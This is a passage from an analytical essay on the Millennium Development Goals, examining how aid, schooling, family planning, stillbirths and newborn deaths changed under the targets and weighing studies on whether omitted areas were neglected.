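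Aid for population programmes matched HIV prevalence fairly well, with a score of 0.58. Aid for basic health scored 0.48 against child mortality. Aid for basic education scored 0.38 against the primary school completion rate, but education aid as a whole scored only 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Similarly, aid for basic drinking water scored 0.40 against lack of access to improved water, but aid for water and sanitation as a whole scored 0.06.

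This is because donors spent most of their education and water money on other things. Only about a third of education aid went to basic education. France spent 19.2 per cent of its aid on education but only 1.2 per cent on basic education, while Britain spent 10 per cent on education and 8.2 per cent on basic education. Thiele and colleagues conclude that donors left a considerable gap between what they said about primary schooling and what they funded. For HIV, donors' spending was much closer to what they said.

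Hailu and Tsukada (2012), in *Is the Distribution of Foreign Aid MDG-Sensitive?*, examined whether donors changed course after 2001, which the single-period results above can't show. They scored 108 countries on how close they were to the targets in 2001, then measured how far aid favoured those with low scores. Their index runs from −1, if all aid goes to the countries furthest behind, to +1, if it all goes to those furthest ahead. It fell from −0.225 in 2001 to −0.305 in 2009, as aid shifted toward countries further behind. The shift was larger for aid through international bodies, from −0.296 to −0.433, than for aid from individual governments, from −0.183 to −0.232.

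Hailu and Tsukada take this as evidence that aid became more sensitive to the goals. But when they measured aid as a share of national income, its link with need was slightly weaker in 2008 than in 2001, and when they measured aid per person, they found no reliable link. Afghanistan was the country furthest from the targets, and donors had other reasons to spend there after 2001, although the correlations hold without it. Countries far from the targets are also mostly poor, so donors who aimed to help the poorest countries, without considering the MDGs, would have produced much the same pattern.

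Both studies also measure only what donors gave. A government that receives aid for primary schools can move its own money elsewhere, so aid figures alone cannot show how the country's total spending changed.

### Four new targets

Governments substantially amended the MDGs only once. The process took more than two years, so some accounts date the amendment to 2005 and others to 2007.

Early in 2005, a task force of the UN Millennium Project called sexual and reproductive health and rights the missing element of the goals. That September, world leaders at a summit in New York committed to universal access to reproductive health by 2015 and to making this part of the MDGs. The commitment did not include a way to measure progress. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports reproductive rights, wrote soon afterwards that UN panels would meet in 2006 to agree on new targets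 and measures. According to Yamin and Boulanger, the indicators for reproductive health were not added until 2007. The official list of January 2008 included the reproductive health target and its indicators, along with three other new targets.

| New target | Deadline | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Full and productive employment and decent work for all | None | Growth in output per worker; share of people in work; workers living on less than $1 a day; people working for themselves or their families |
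| Universal access to reproductive health | 2015 | Contraceptive use; births to adolescents; antenatal care; unmet need for family planning |
| HIV/AIDS treatment for all who need it | 2010 | Share of people with advanced infection who have access to antiretroviral drugs |
| A significant reduction in the rate of biodiversity loss | 2010 | Fish stocks; water use; protected areas; threatened species |

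The list grew by only three targets, because the employment target replaced the earlier one on youth employment. Contraceptive use moved from the HIV/AIDS goal to the maternal health goal.

The UN Population Fund (UNFPA) lobbied hardest for the reproductive health target, which George W. Bush's White House prominently opposed. The HIV target came from the campaigners who had got HIV onto the first list and had kept lobbying since.

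A lack of data can't explain why reproductive health was added late. The most important of its new indicators was unmet need for family planning. By the standard definition, a woman has an unmet need if she is 15 to 49, married or living with a partner, and able to become pregnant, wants no more children or none for at least two years, and uses no contraception. The Guttmacher Institute points out that large household surveys in developing countries had reported this figure in a standard form since the late 1980s. The measure usually leaves out unmarried women, but it was much more reliable than the estimates of maternal deaths that the drafters had accepted in 2001.

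By the time reproductive health had indicators, about half of the period from 2001 to 2015 had passed, and the HIV treatment and biodiversity targets had about three years left.

Some subjects also gained little from getting onto the list. In a study summarised by Fukuda-Parr and colleagues, Rolph van der Hoeven found that employment remained neglected after it had its own target. HIV treatment, by contrast, already had rising budgets and a well-organised movement behind it. The comparison suggests that a new target helps most where somebody is ready to use it.

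### Family planning as a test

Family planning is the best available test of whether the list affected where aid money went, because it was left off the list from 2001 until the 2007 amendment. If the list mattered much, money for family planning should have fallen behind in those years and caught up afterwards.

Specialists disagree about whether funding for family planning fell at all. John Bongaarts and Steven Sinding had written that it was down by 30 per cent since the mid-1990s. In an exchange of letters, *The Decline in Funding for Family Planning* (Petroni, Bongaarts and Sinding, 2009), Suzanne Petroni replied that the donor survey behind such figures could not support the claim. She had filled in that survey for both the US government and a foundation.

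The survey asked donors to divide their spending between family planning, reproductive health, HIV and other sexually transmitted infections, and research. Reported spending on family planning fell from $723 million in 1995 to $501 million in 2005, while spending on reproductive health rose from $237 million to $1.15 billion. Combined funding for the two categories rose by about 70 per cent. Many donors had stopped running separate family planning programmes because the 1994 Cairo conference had urged them to combine services. Britain, Sweden and Norway each reported spending nothing on family planning in 2005, although all three were paying for it within broader programmes.

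Bongaarts and Sinding accepted that the categories overlapped, and recalculated assuming that half of all reproductive health money went to family planning. Spending on family planning then fell from $842 million in 1995 to $718 million in 2007 after inflation, a drop of 15 per cent, which was half the drop they had originally calculated. The result depends heavily on the share assumed. Their numbers imply that spending fell by more than 60 per cent if none of the reproductive health money went to family planning, stayed level if about two thirds of it did, and rose by about a fifth if all of it did.

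They had reasons not to go as high as two thirds. Emergency obstetric care and the treatment of infections, which also came out of reproductive health budgets, were growing quickly, and people running programmes reported shortages of contraceptives. A modest fall therefore seems more likely than not. Family planning much more clearly lost ground to HIV within population aid, which had roughly quadrupled.

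Even if spending did fall, it is hard to attribute the fall to the MDGs. The figures in the exchange start in 1995 and end in 2005 or 2007, so part of the fall may have come before 2001, while reproductive health was still on the donors' own list. Birth rates had also been falling across most of the world, which weakened the old argument that family planning was needed to slow population growth.

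### After the amendment

*Donor funding for family planning* (Grollman, Cavallaro and colleagues, 2018) avoided some of these problems by using a dataset whose compilers had reviewed individual aid records and classified each by purpose. The paper counted the money donors had paid out, at 2013 prices. The total fell from $402 million in 2003 to $137 million in 2004, rose to $360 million in 2005, and stayed around $300 million in 2006 and 2007. It then rose to $452 million in 2008, $748 million in 2012 and $886 million in 2013.

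Donor spending on family planning began to rise the year after the new indicators were added, which suggests that the amendment helped. The rise also counts against Yamin and Boulanger's view that family planning stayed on the margins until at least 2012, since by then donors were spending more than twice as much on it as in 2007.

But aid for maternal and child health was rising overall. From 2005 to 2013, family planning stayed between 4 and 6 per cent of all aid for reproductive, maternal, newborn and child health. If the amendment had made donors give family planning higher priority within that group, its share should have risen. The target may have helped family planning keep pace, or may have raised aid for the whole group, but these figures don't show that it did either.

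American policy is a strong rival explanation, because the United States provided 70 per cent of the money over the 11 years. In 2001 the Bush administration brought back the "Mexico City policy", which barred US funds for foreign organisations that provided abortions or information about them. The administration later cut off support for UNFPA. Grollman and colleagues say the weak funding between 2003 and 2007 is consistent with the policy, and note that other donors didn't make up the difference.

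However, the policy poorly explains the sharpest swing. US spending fell from $183 million in 2003 to $34 million in 2004, then rose to $253 million in 2005, with the same policy in force throughout. The timing of payments is a more likely cause. A change of president cannot explain why the recovery began in 2008, when Bush was still in office, but it could have contributed to the growth after that.

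The omission and the American policy also had a common source. Conservative religious groups had helped to keep reproductive health out of the goals, and from 2001 the United States, which paid for most family planning aid, had a government sympathetic to them. Their opposition could have caused both the omission and the weak funding, even if no donor ever consulted the list.

HIV is a weaker explanation for these years than for the late 1990s. HIV and other sexual health programmes together received around 30 per cent of the aid for mothers, children and reproductive health throughout 2003 to 2013, so their share was not growing at the expense of family planning.

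The London summit on family planning in July 2012 came too late to explain most of the rise, because about three quarters of the growth since 2007 had already happened by 2012. The summit drew pledges of $2.6 billion, and Grollman and colleagues think it may account for part of the 18 per cent increase between 2012 and 2013.

The amendment made unmet need an official indicator, which gave donors a reason to send money where unmet need was highest. Grollman and colleagues calculated the share of the money that went to the countries with the highest rates, which together held a fifth of the total unmet need. That share was 18 per cent in 2003, 36 per cent in 2008 and 37 per cent in 2013. Nearly all of the change came by 2008, when the indicator was barely a year old, and American, British and Dutch aid documents had their own emphasis on unmet need. The share going to the countries with the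 lowest rates fell later, from 17 per cent in 2008 to 2 per cent in 2013, so the indicator could still have had some effect.

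## 2001 to 2015: Primary school places, secondary schooling and learning

Aid figures leave out what governments did with their own budgets and teachers. Education is the best place to look for this, because the goals included primary schooling but left out secondary. Bisbee and colleagues ran the only study designed to test whether governments neglected secondary schools as a result.

### The leader's problem

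Their model comes from a standard theory of how leaders stay in power. A leader needs the support of a share ω of the people who have some say in who governs. This share is small where a leader answers only to a few generals, and can be as large as half in a democracy. In each period a challenger offers to spend the whole budget on winning those supporters over.

The leader can spend the budget B on primary schooling (p), on secondary and higher education (h), or on private favours worth t to each supporter, and keeps the rest:

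leader's gain = B − p − h − ω·t

Everyone benefits from schools, but the leader has to pay for favours separately for each supporter, so ω multiplies only t. Supporters can count on future favours from the present leader, whereas a challenger might drop them after taking power. The leader can therefore always outbid the challenger without spending the whole budget, and looks for the cheapest mix of schools and favours that keeps their support.

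The model represents the MDGs as a bonus for raising p to a fixed threshold, and a leader who pursues the bonus cuts h.

Suppose there are no private favours and supporters are content once √p + √h reaches 6, where p and h are spending on primary and secondary schooling. The cheapest way for the leader to satisfy them is to spend 9 units on each level, or 18 in total. If the bonus requires 16 units of primary spending, that contributes 4 of the 6, and the leader needs only 4 units of secondary spending. Secondary spending falls from 9 units to 4, even though total spending on schools rises to 20. The leader will do this if the bonus is worth more than the 2 extra units.

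The result depends on supporters demanding no more than before, which holds in the model because only the sitting leader can earn the bonus. If the bonus were aid that a challenger could also promise to bring in, supporters could demand more, and secondary schooling might not fall. The model also assumes that people value the two levels of schooling independently. In practice, parents whose child has just finished primary school are likely to want a secondary school more than they did before.

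Favours are expensive for a leader who needs many supporters, so accountable governments rely more on schools to win support and start closer to the threshold. Bisbee and colleagues show that only governments below a certain level of accountability reduce secondary schooling in response to the bonus. The least accountable governments don't necessarily make the biggest cuts. They have to raise primary schooling further, but they also have less secondary schooling to begin with, and cutting a scarce service loses more support.

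The cut-off also requires assuming that every country can reach the threshold. Bisbee and colleagues defend this by arguing that donors could be expected to direct their money to make the goals achievable. But the threshold was universal primary schooling, and some of the least accountable governments were a long way from it. In the model, a leader who cannot reach the threshold ignores it.

### The enrolment tests

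Bisbee and colleagues tested these predictions with UNESCO enrolment data for 1980 to 2010. They dropped countries with less than ten years of data and filled gaps in the rest with statistical estimates. They report that this left 114 countries, but most of their tables seem to cover more, since 5,115 yearly observations would be 165 countries over 31 years. Their figures combine secondary with tertiary enrolment, so growth in universities could hide problems in secondary enrolment. They count every year from 2000 as "after" the goals, although the UN did not publish the list until September 2001.

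Primary enrolment grew faster after 2000 in all five versions of a test of enrolment growth. The same test on secondary and tertiary enrolment is the most direct check on whether secondary schooling suffered, and it showed no sign of a slowdown. All five estimates were positive, though four were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

They also estimated that, after allowing for each country's own time trend, the gap between primary and secondary enrolment rates was 1.9 to 4.8 percentage points wider after 2000. The two largest estimates, 4.4 and 4.8, are for non-democracies only. In the same calculations, the gap in democracies widened by less than one point. The other estimates in the range are between 1.9 and 2.5.

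The last test by Bisbee and colleagues estimated how much primary enrolment tends to accompany a given amount of secondary enrolment in the long run. That amount also rose after 2000. The method assumes that the two rates move together over time. Separate checks supported that assumption in only about half of the countries, but the results were similar when Bisbee and colleagues used only those countries.

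They also asked whether aid caused the growth in primary enrolment. Aid for primary schooling did rise after 2000, especially for countries with low enrolment, but it explained only a small part of the growth, and the estimate was not reliably different from zero. In countries with incomes of up to $1,000 a head in 2000, average aid for primary schooling rose only from $0.66 to $1.27 per person a year.

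In the same countries, aid for secondary schooling fell from $0.28 to $0.19 per person. That is displacement, and it doesn't show up in the totals for education aid, which rose. But the drop was only nine cents, and the amounts varied so much between countries that a few large projects could account for it.

### Whether secondary schooling lost out

The averages that Bisbee and colleagues publish alongside their tests look quite different from the tests themselves.

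| Average enrolment rate, per cent | 1980–1999 | 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| All countries: primary | 96.1 | 102.6 |
| All countries: secondary and tertiary | 58.7 | 72.2 |
| All countries: gap | 37.4 | 30.4 |
| Poorest countries: primary | 80.7 | 95.5 |
| Poorest countries: secondary and tertiary | 31.7 | 43.4 |
| Poorest countries: gap | 49.0 | 52.1 |

Secondary and tertiary enrolment rose by 13.5 percentage points overall and by 11.7 points in the poorest countries, those with incomes of up to $1,000 a head. The gap with primary enrolment narrowed by about 7 points in the full sample, and by about the same amount when Bisbee and colleagues excluded rich countries. It widened only in the poorest countries, and even there secondary enrolment grew proportionally faster, by 37 per cent compared with 18 per cent for primary.

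The tests probably point the other way because of the time trends. Secondary enrolment had been catching up with primary for years, but after 2000 it seems to have done so more slowly than earlier trends predicted. Bisbee and colleagues write at one point that the rise in primary enrolment "was accompanied by a decline in secondary enrollment", but their own averages contradict this. They conclude, more carefully, that secondary enrolment would have been "even higher" without the MDGs, which is a claim of relative neglect rather than displacement.

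The widening gap is weak evidence even of relative neglect, because a surge in primary enrolment could have caused it. A child who started a six-year primary school in 2002 would not reach secondary school until 2008, and the data end in 2010. A government that planned to expand both levels equally would therefore show a widening gap for several years. The primary figures also include pupils outside the official age range, which is why the averages exceed 100 per cent. When a country abolishes school fees, older children who missed primary school may enrol all at once, raising the primary rate long before any of them can affect the secondary rate.

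There is also no comparison group of countries without the goals, and Bisbee and colleagues say that they are not making causal claims. Universal primary schooling had been an international aim since 1990, so countries were already under some of the same pressure before 2000.

If the whole widening of 1.9 to 2.5 points came at the expense of secondary schooling, enrolment after 2000 would have averaged 74 or 75 per cent without the goals, instead of 72. That loss would be real but small compared with the 13.5 points gained.

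Completion rates cover a longer period and separate the two stages of secondary school. The world figures below are from UNESCO's *Global Education Monitoring Report* (2026).

| Share completing, per cent | 1990 | 2000 | 2015 | Points gained per year, 1990–2000 | Points gained per year, 2000–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 72.3 | 77.3 | 84.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Lower secondary | 51.8 | 60.3 | 73.3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
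| Upper secondary | 30.6 | 37.2 | 52.9 | 0.66 | 1.05 |

Primary completion rose at almost exactly the same pace as before, lower secondary completion also kept its pace, and upper secondary completion accelerated. If governments had moved effort from secondary to primary schools, primary completion should have sped up and secondary completion should have slowed down. World averages mostly reflect large countries, so the pattern could have been different in small, poor ones, but the averages do rule out a general shift away from secondary schooling.

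The evidence therefore shows no displacement of secondary schooling in the average country. Poor non-democracies, where the gap widened, may have neglected it somewhat relative to primary schooling, but a surge of new primary pupils would explain the wider gap equally well.

### Transparency and democracy

The study's more useful idea may be that a list of targets has less effect on a government that already has to answer to its own people. Citizens who know how their schools are doing learn little from an international league table, and a government that depends on their votes cannot easily change what it provides.

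Bisbee and colleagues measured accountability by whether a country was a democracy and by how much economic data its government published, which they call transparency. They estimate that growth in primary enrolment sped up more after 2000 in less transparent countries, and that in non-democracies this extra growth disappears at a score of about 3.7 on their transparency index. The average score after 2000 was 2.0.

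They conclude that transparency matters more than democracy, and that lists like the MDGs work mainly by giving people information, but their results are mixed. When they tested both measures together, only transparency mattered for primary growth and for the long-run relationship between the primary and secondary levels, while only democracy mattered for the gap between primary and secondary enrolment.

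Transparency could also be a proxy for income. Governments in poor countries publish less data, and poor countries had more room to improve because more of their children were out of primary school. The tests do not let the change after 2000 vary with income. Governments that publish little data are also likely to have more gaps in their enrolment figures. If so, the results for opaque countries depend most heavily on values that Bisbee and colleagues had to estimate.

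If the pattern is real, accountable governments diverted less effort from secondary schooling, but they also did less in response to the goal itself. The list's effects, both wanted and unwanted, would then have been largest where citizens had the least power to correct them.

### Pupils who could not read

The MDGs also left out most of what children are supposed to learn at school. None of their indicators tested pupils.

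Tests by other groups found that many pupils were learning very little. *The Long-Run Decline of Education Quality in the Developing World* (Le Nestour, Moscoviz and Sandefur, 2022) cites one study in which Indian pupils scored on average at about the 5th percentile for pupils of a similar grade in rich countries. It cites another in which nearly 80 per cent of South African children could not read for meaning in any language by the fourth grade.

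The best-known figure is for "learning poverty", which the World Bank defines as being unable to read and understand a simple text by age 10. The Bank first estimated it at 53 per cent of children in low- and middle-income countries, then raised the estimate to 70 per cent in 2022. The measure is a poor guide to what happens in classrooms, because it counts every child who is out of school as unable to read. If a tenth of children are out of school and half of the pupils can't read, learning poverty is 55 per cent. If that tenth enrolled and half of them learned to read, it would fall to 50 per cent with no improvement in teaching.

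A low score in one year doesn't show that a list of targets caused the neglect of learning, because schools may have been just as bad before the list existed.

### A decline older than the goals

There are few old test results from poor countries, so Le Nestour and colleagues used household surveys that had asked adults in 87 developing countries to read short sentences aloud. They grouped the adults by year of birth and estimated how likely someone with five years of schooling was to be able to read, for people born as early as the 1950s. They call this likelihood the quality of education.

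An older woman might read badly because her school was poor, or because she has forgotten what she learned. One survey might also have used harder sentences than another. Year of birth plus age gives the year of the survey, so no amount of data can separate the effects of all three without an assumption. Le Nestour and colleagues assume that no steady trend from one survey to the next affects people of all ages, such as adults learning to read in large numbers. They note in support that very few adults who never went to school can read, and that this has not changed.

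Their results show a steeper decline for women in sub-Saharan Africa than for women in any other region. The second column is based on the assumption that children attend primary school between the ages of 6 and 11.

| Born in | In primary school | Able to read after five years of school | With at least five years of school | Able to read, all women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1956–1970 | 70.2% | 27.3% | 30.6% |
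| 1960s | 1966–1980 | 66.3% | 42.4% | 43.3% |
| 1970s | 1976–1990 | 60.7% | 50.2% | 49.4% |
| 1980s | 1986–2000 | 53.7% | 55.7% | 54.3% |
| 1990s | 1996–2010 | 42.6% | 67.4% | 63.8% |

The decline began before the MDGs. Of the 27.6-point fall between the first group and the last, 16.5 points occurred among women who finished primary school by about 2000. More than a third of the total fall occurred among women who finished by about 1990, before any of the international lists.

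But the largest drop, 11.1 points, came in the group that was partly at school under the MDGs. In all five regions that Le Nestour and colleagues cover, the estimates are lower for women born in the 1990s than for those born in the 1980s. So the dates don't rule out that the goals made things worse.

The last drop calls for caution, partly because the surveys test only adults who never reached secondary school and assume that the others can read. As secondary schooling spreads, the people who leave after five years are increasingly those who were struggling or very poor. The estimates for Vietnam stop in the mid-1990s because too few people after that left school so early. Growth in secondary schooling can therefore make primary schools look worse than they are.

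The mix of children who start school has also changed, with more coming from less privileged homes. Le Nestour and colleagues used adult height as a rough sign of childhood nutrition. Women born in the 1960s who had been to school were on average 0.47 centimetres taller than women in general, but for those born in the 1990s the difference was 0.27 centimetres. When the researchers adjusted for the share of each age group that attended school and the share that went on to secondary school, the decline for women across all countries shrank only from 5.2 to 4.6 points a decade. These adjustments are crude, but they suggest that changes in who attends explain only part of the decline.

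The size of the decline is also uncertain. In 2023 the researchers dropped an early Indian survey that they no longer trusted, which made India's estimated decline less steep. The Center for Global Development, the think tank that published the study, describes the overall picture as "stagnation, at best".

### More places and less learning

Learning could have suffered because governments enrolled children faster than they could hire and train teachers. Le Nestour and colleagues examined this in countries that abolished primary school fees between 1975 and 1999. The share of children reaching grade five rose by 0.7 points a year before the change and by 1.2 afterwards. The decline in quality also sped up, from 0.2 points a year to 0.6 for women and 1.1 for men. With women and men counted separately, quality got significantly worse relative to its earlier trend in 20 cases and better in 3,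 with no clear change in 27. The researchers are not entirely consistent about this result, since they report no significant break on average in their introduction.

All of these governments acted before the MDGs existed, so rapid expansion seems able to lower quality without a UN list of targets. If the MDGs led governments to expand primary schools faster than they otherwise would have, they probably made this problem worse. The MDGs are most likely to have sped up expansion in the poorest countries, where primary enrolment rose by 15 percentage points. It is doubtful that they did so for the world as a whole, because primary completion rose no faster after 2000 than before.

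The indicators may also have encouraged promoting pupils to the next grade whether or not they had learned anything. One MDG indicator was the share of first-graders who reach the last grade, and a school can raise that share by no longer making weak pupils repeat a year. According to the *Global Education Monitoring Report*, the repetition rate in primary school has fallen by 62 per cent since 2000. Le Nestour and colleagues find that an extra year of repetition by grade five is associated with literacy about 13 points higher among women and 6 points higher among men. However, allowing for repetition did not reduce the long-term decline in their estimates, and neither source shows that governments changed their rules to meet the goal.

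Learning fell among pupils but not across the whole population. Among African women born in the 1990s, fewer than half of those with five years of schooling could read, but 64 per cent of all women could, up from 54 per cent in the previous cohort. This probably overstates literacy somewhat, because the researchers had to assume that everyone who reached secondary school could read. The extra school places added far more readers than the fall in quality removed. A minister who cared only about the number of people who can read might have chosen to expand places even without a target list.

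So literacy in the population was not displaced, although each year of school produced less of it. Relative neglect is plausible here too, since governments might have produced more readers with the same money by spending more of it on teaching and less on new places. Showing that the MDGs were responsible would require an estimate of how governments would have divided the money without them, and nobody has produced a convincing one.

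### Learning up to 2026

Learning results have remained poor since then. According to *Quality education*, a chapter of the United Nations' 2026 progress report, 58 per cent of children worldwide could read at a minimum level at the end of primary school in 2019, and 44 per cent reached the minimum in mathematics. The chapter has no recent global figures, but in 57 countries with comparable results, only 47 per cent of students reached the reading minimum in 2022, down from 59 per cent ten years earlier.

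A push for primary school places does not easily explain that fall. Most of the 57 countries are middle- or high-income, and such countries generally had most of their children in primary school already. The period also includes the school closures of the pandemic.

More recent results come from single countries and regions. Prokerala's *Literacy on paper, learning in crisis* reports that 50.2 per cent of children aged 7 to 14 in Bangladesh met a basic reading standard in a 2025 household survey, up from 48.8 per cent in 2019. Among fifth-year pupils, the share fell from 63.5 per cent to 62 per cent. The World Bank's *PISA 2025* reports that in the latest round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, more than half of those in Latin America fell short of the minimum level in reading and three quarters fell short in mathematics.

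The World Bank (2026) also reports that two thirds of low- and middle-income countries have declined in at least one of nutrition, learning and workforce skills over the past 15 years. The figure doesn't show how many declined in learning.

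## 2001 to 2015: Deaths that were counted, deaths that were not, and the quality of water

The MDGs' health goals allow a closer comparison than schooling does, because they counted some deaths and left out others that were very similar. A baby who ran short of oxygen during a long labour might die just before or just after birth, and a good midwife could often have prevented either death. A death just after birth counted against the country's record on child mortality, but a death just before birth was a stillbirth, which no MDG indicator covered.

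In international comparisons, a stillbirth is a baby born with no signs of life after at least 28 weeks of pregnancy. *Countdown to 2015*, an analysis of donor funding for health before and just after birth, compares the fall in stillbirths with the falls in three kinds of death that the MDGs did cover. The yearly rates in the last column are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Deaths | Place in the MDGs | Fall in the rate, 2000–2015, per cent | Fall per year, per cent |
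|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers | Own target | 37 | 3.0 |
| Newborns (first 28 days) | Part of the under-five target | 38 | 3.1 |
| Children from one month to five years | Part of the under-five target | 50 | 4.5 |
| Stillbirths | None | 26 | 2.0 |

Stillbirths fell more slowly than the deaths covered by the targets. In *Stillbirths*, Lawn, Blencowe and colleagues attribute this to the greater attention the targets brought to those other deaths. They found that donors mentioned stillbirth only four times in the descriptions of more than 2 million aid payments between 2002 and 2013. That count is a better measure of attention than of money, since a grant to train midwives prevents stillbirths whether or not its description mentions them.

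The stillbirth rate fell, so there is no sign of displacement. Relative neglect is possible, but there is no earlier trend to project forward, because the World Health Organization (WHO) first published global estimates in 2011 and the current UN series starts in 2000. The case for neglect therefore depends on the comparison in the table and on the assumption that stillbirths would otherwise have fallen as fast as the other deaths.

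### How well anyone counted stillbirths

Most of the stillbirth figures come from a model. Blencowe, Cousens and colleagues (2016), in *National, regional, and worldwide estimates of stillbirth rates in 2015*, estimated rates for 195 countries, of which only 39 had records good enough to show their own trend. For the other 156, they used a model that predicts the stillbirth rate from newborn mortality, national income, women's schooling and a few other statistics, adjusted to any local data they could find.

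In that formula, a 3.1 per cent fall in newborn mortality lowers the predicted stillbirth rate by only about 1 per cent. Any further fall must come from the other statistics. Where local data are scarce, the formula therefore tends to make estimated stillbirths fall more slowly than newborn deaths. It cannot show whether a particular government neglected stillbirths after 2001, and Blencowe and colleagues acknowledge that it might miss real changes over time. Their uncertainty range for the total fall in stillbirths is 7 to 42 per cent, or roughly 0.5 to 3.5 per cent a year, which includes the annual fall in newborn mortality.

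Hug, You and colleagues (2021), in *Global, regional, and national estimates and trends in stillbirths*, used a better model and more data, although they discarded 46 per cent of the data points as unreliable. They estimate that from 2000 to 2019 stillbirths fell by 2.3 per cent a year (range 1.7 to 2.7), newborn deaths by 2.9 per cent (2.5 to 3.2), and deaths between one month and five years by 4.3 per cent (3.8 to 4.7). Stillbirths clearly fell more slowly than deaths after the first month, but the ranges for stillbirths and newborn deaths overlap slightly.

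The newest UN estimates further narrow the gap between the yearly declines in newborn deaths and stillbirths up to 2015, from 1.1 percentage points to about 0.6. UNICEF puts the stillbirth rate at 22.6 per 1,000 births in 2000 and 14.3 in 2023, when about 1.9 million babies were stillborn. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reports that in the UN's estimates stillbirths have fallen 53 per cent more slowly since 2015 than they did from 2000 to 2015. These figures imply a fall of about 2.4 per cent a year up to 2015 and 1.1 per cent since. *Global, regional, and national levels and trends in under 5, infant, and neonatal mortality* (2026) gives the newest estimate for newborn deaths, a fall of 3.0 per cent a year up to 2015.

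Revisions of that size are common. In 2012, Pitt, Lawn and colleagues could still report in *Donor Funding for Newborn Survival* that newborn mortality was falling by only 2.1 per cent a year, about the same as the later estimate for stillbirths.

### Whether stillbirths are harder to prevent

Lawn and colleagues call it a myth that most stillbirths are unavoidable, because in 18 countries with reliable data, congenital abnormalities typically accounted for only 7.4 per cent of stillbirths. According to Blencowe and colleagues, sub-Saharan Africa had 28.7 stillbirths per 1,000 births in 2015 and rich countries had 3.4. Eastern Asia halved its rate in 15 years, a fall of 4.5 per cent a year, although there was no target for stillbirths.

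But stillbirth rates fell by only 1.8 per cent a year in rich countries, where the MDGs had little influence on how hospitals cared for pregnant women. Those rates were already low, which left less room to improve, but the slow decline suggests that progress on stillbirths may lag for reasons unrelated to any target list.

Preventable deaths can still be expensive to prevent. Many of the older children died of infections, which health workers can help prevent by delivering vaccines and bed nets in occasional campaigns. But saving a baby during labour requires trained staff to be available at any hour, and sometimes a surgeon.

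Stillbirths during labour fell faster than stillbirths before labour. UNICEF's *Standing Up for Stillbirth* (2025) reports that the share occurring during labour fell from 55 per cent in 2000 to 46 per cent in 2023. Applying those shares to the overall rates, stillbirths during labour fell from about 12.4 to 6.6 per 1,000 births, or 2.7 per cent a year, while stillbirths before labour fell from about 10.2 to 7.7, or 1.2 per cent a year.

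Stillbirths during labour therefore fell almost as fast as newborn deaths. The MDGs had an indicator for births attended by skilled health workers, and skilled care during labour can save both mother and baby. Care earlier in pregnancy, which matters more for preventing deaths before labour, had no indicator until the amendment of 2007. The fall in stillbirths during labour looks like a spillover from a listed item to an omitted one. The evidence is only suggestive, because fewer than half of countries report when stillbirths happen, and deaths before labour may be harder to prevent.

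### Newborn deaths and the target on a total

Newborn deaths lagged even though they counted towards the under-five target. None of that target's indicators separated out the first month of life.

A target for a total encourages spending on whichever part is cheapest to change. Suppose that a country has 100 child deaths per 1,000 births, 40 in the first month and 60 later. Preventing a later death costs $1,000 and preventing a newborn death costs $2,000. With $20,000 to spend per 1,000 births, the health ministry can prevent 20 later deaths or 10 newborn deaths. Every death counts equally towards the target, so the ministry spends everything on older children. Total deaths fall by a fifth, to 80, while newborn deaths remain at 40.

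A ministry that ignored the target and wanted only to save as many children as possible would do the same, so a lag in one part of a total does not prove that anything went wrong. The lag does become a problem if the expensive part needs years of preparation, because a ministry that puts off training midwives until the cheaper options run out will have no midwives to send when it needs them.

Because the under-five total included newborn deaths, it also limited how long anyone could ignore them. They made up 45 per cent of under-five deaths in 2015 and, as the rates in the table imply, about 40 per cent in 2000. The share was much the same in 1990, the baseline year. At that share, a country that prevented every death after the first month would cut its total by only about 60 per cent, short of the two-thirds target.

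Campaigners for newborn health made good use of the child mortality target. Lawn and colleagues write that newborns gained attention less because millions of them were dying than because the target depended on them. *Setting the global health agenda*, a study of how the issue rose, reports that 20 African governments asked WHO for technical advice after *The Lancet* ran a series on newborn survival in 2005. By 2008, 33 African governments had newborn health strategies that supported the MDGs. The Gates Foundation gave $565 million between 2008 and 2014 in grants with large newborn components. Campaigners against stillbirth could not make the same argument, because preventing stillbirths would not bring a country closer to the target.

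Newborn deaths fell faster under the MDGs than before. The 2026 mortality study implies that the yearly decline went from about 1.8 per cent in the 1990s to 3.0 per cent between 2000 and 2015, while the decline for all children under five went from 2.0 to 3.9 per cent. According to *Improving Newborn Survival in Low-Income Countries*, the campaigns known as the "child survival revolution", which began long before the goals, had also largely overlooked newborns. The MDGs may have done less for newborns than for older children, but newborns were probably better off with the goals than without them.

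The SDGs gave newborn deaths their own target in 2015. Their yearly decline has since slowed to 1.3 per cent, during a general slowdown in progress on child deaths. A separate target was not enough to maintain the earlier pace.

### Measles and maternal deaths

Measles vaccination was one of only three indicators for child mortality. Diaz-Martinez and Gibbons, in a study summarised by Fukuda-Parr and colleagues, object that measles caused only about 4 per cent of under-five deaths. They suspect that the drafters picked the indicator because measles vaccination is easy.

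The 4 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because vaccination helps to keep it low. *Sub-Saharan Africa's Mothers, Newborns, and Children* reports that measles deaths in Africa fell dramatically as more children were immunised. If a government stopped vaccinating because few children now die of measles, more would soon die. The stronger objection is that the goal had no indicator for treating pneumonia or diarrhoea, or for care in the first days of life, so a health minister could neglect these services and still look good on measles vaccination, the one service the goal tracked.

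The main indicator for maternal health had a different fault, which was that it was hard to measure. The maternal mortality ratio is the number of women who die from causes related to pregnancy or childbirth per 100,000 live births. Countries that do not register every death have to estimate it from surveys or models, and even a large survey finds few such deaths. If the true ratio is 400, a survey covering 10,000 births should find about 40 deaths, but chance could easily produce any number from 28 to 52, which would put the estimated ratio anywhere from 280 to 520. The MDG target was to cut the ratio by three quarters in 25 years, or about 5.4 per cent a year. Three years of progress at that pace would lower the expected number of deaths in the survey from 40 to about 34, a change too small for the survey to detect.

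The figure could therefore improve or fail to improve regardless of what a minister did. According to Fukuda-Parr and colleagues, Yamin and Boulanger found that the indicator encouraged investment in increasingly sophisticated modelling of poor data. Meanwhile, in many countries, the health information systems that ministries need for planning languished. The share of births with a skilled attendant was a more practical guide, since surveys can measure it fairly well.

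The maternal figure in the table above is also uncertain for this reason. Lawn and colleagues put the fall at 3.4 per cent a year instead of 3.0.

### Counting pipes and wells

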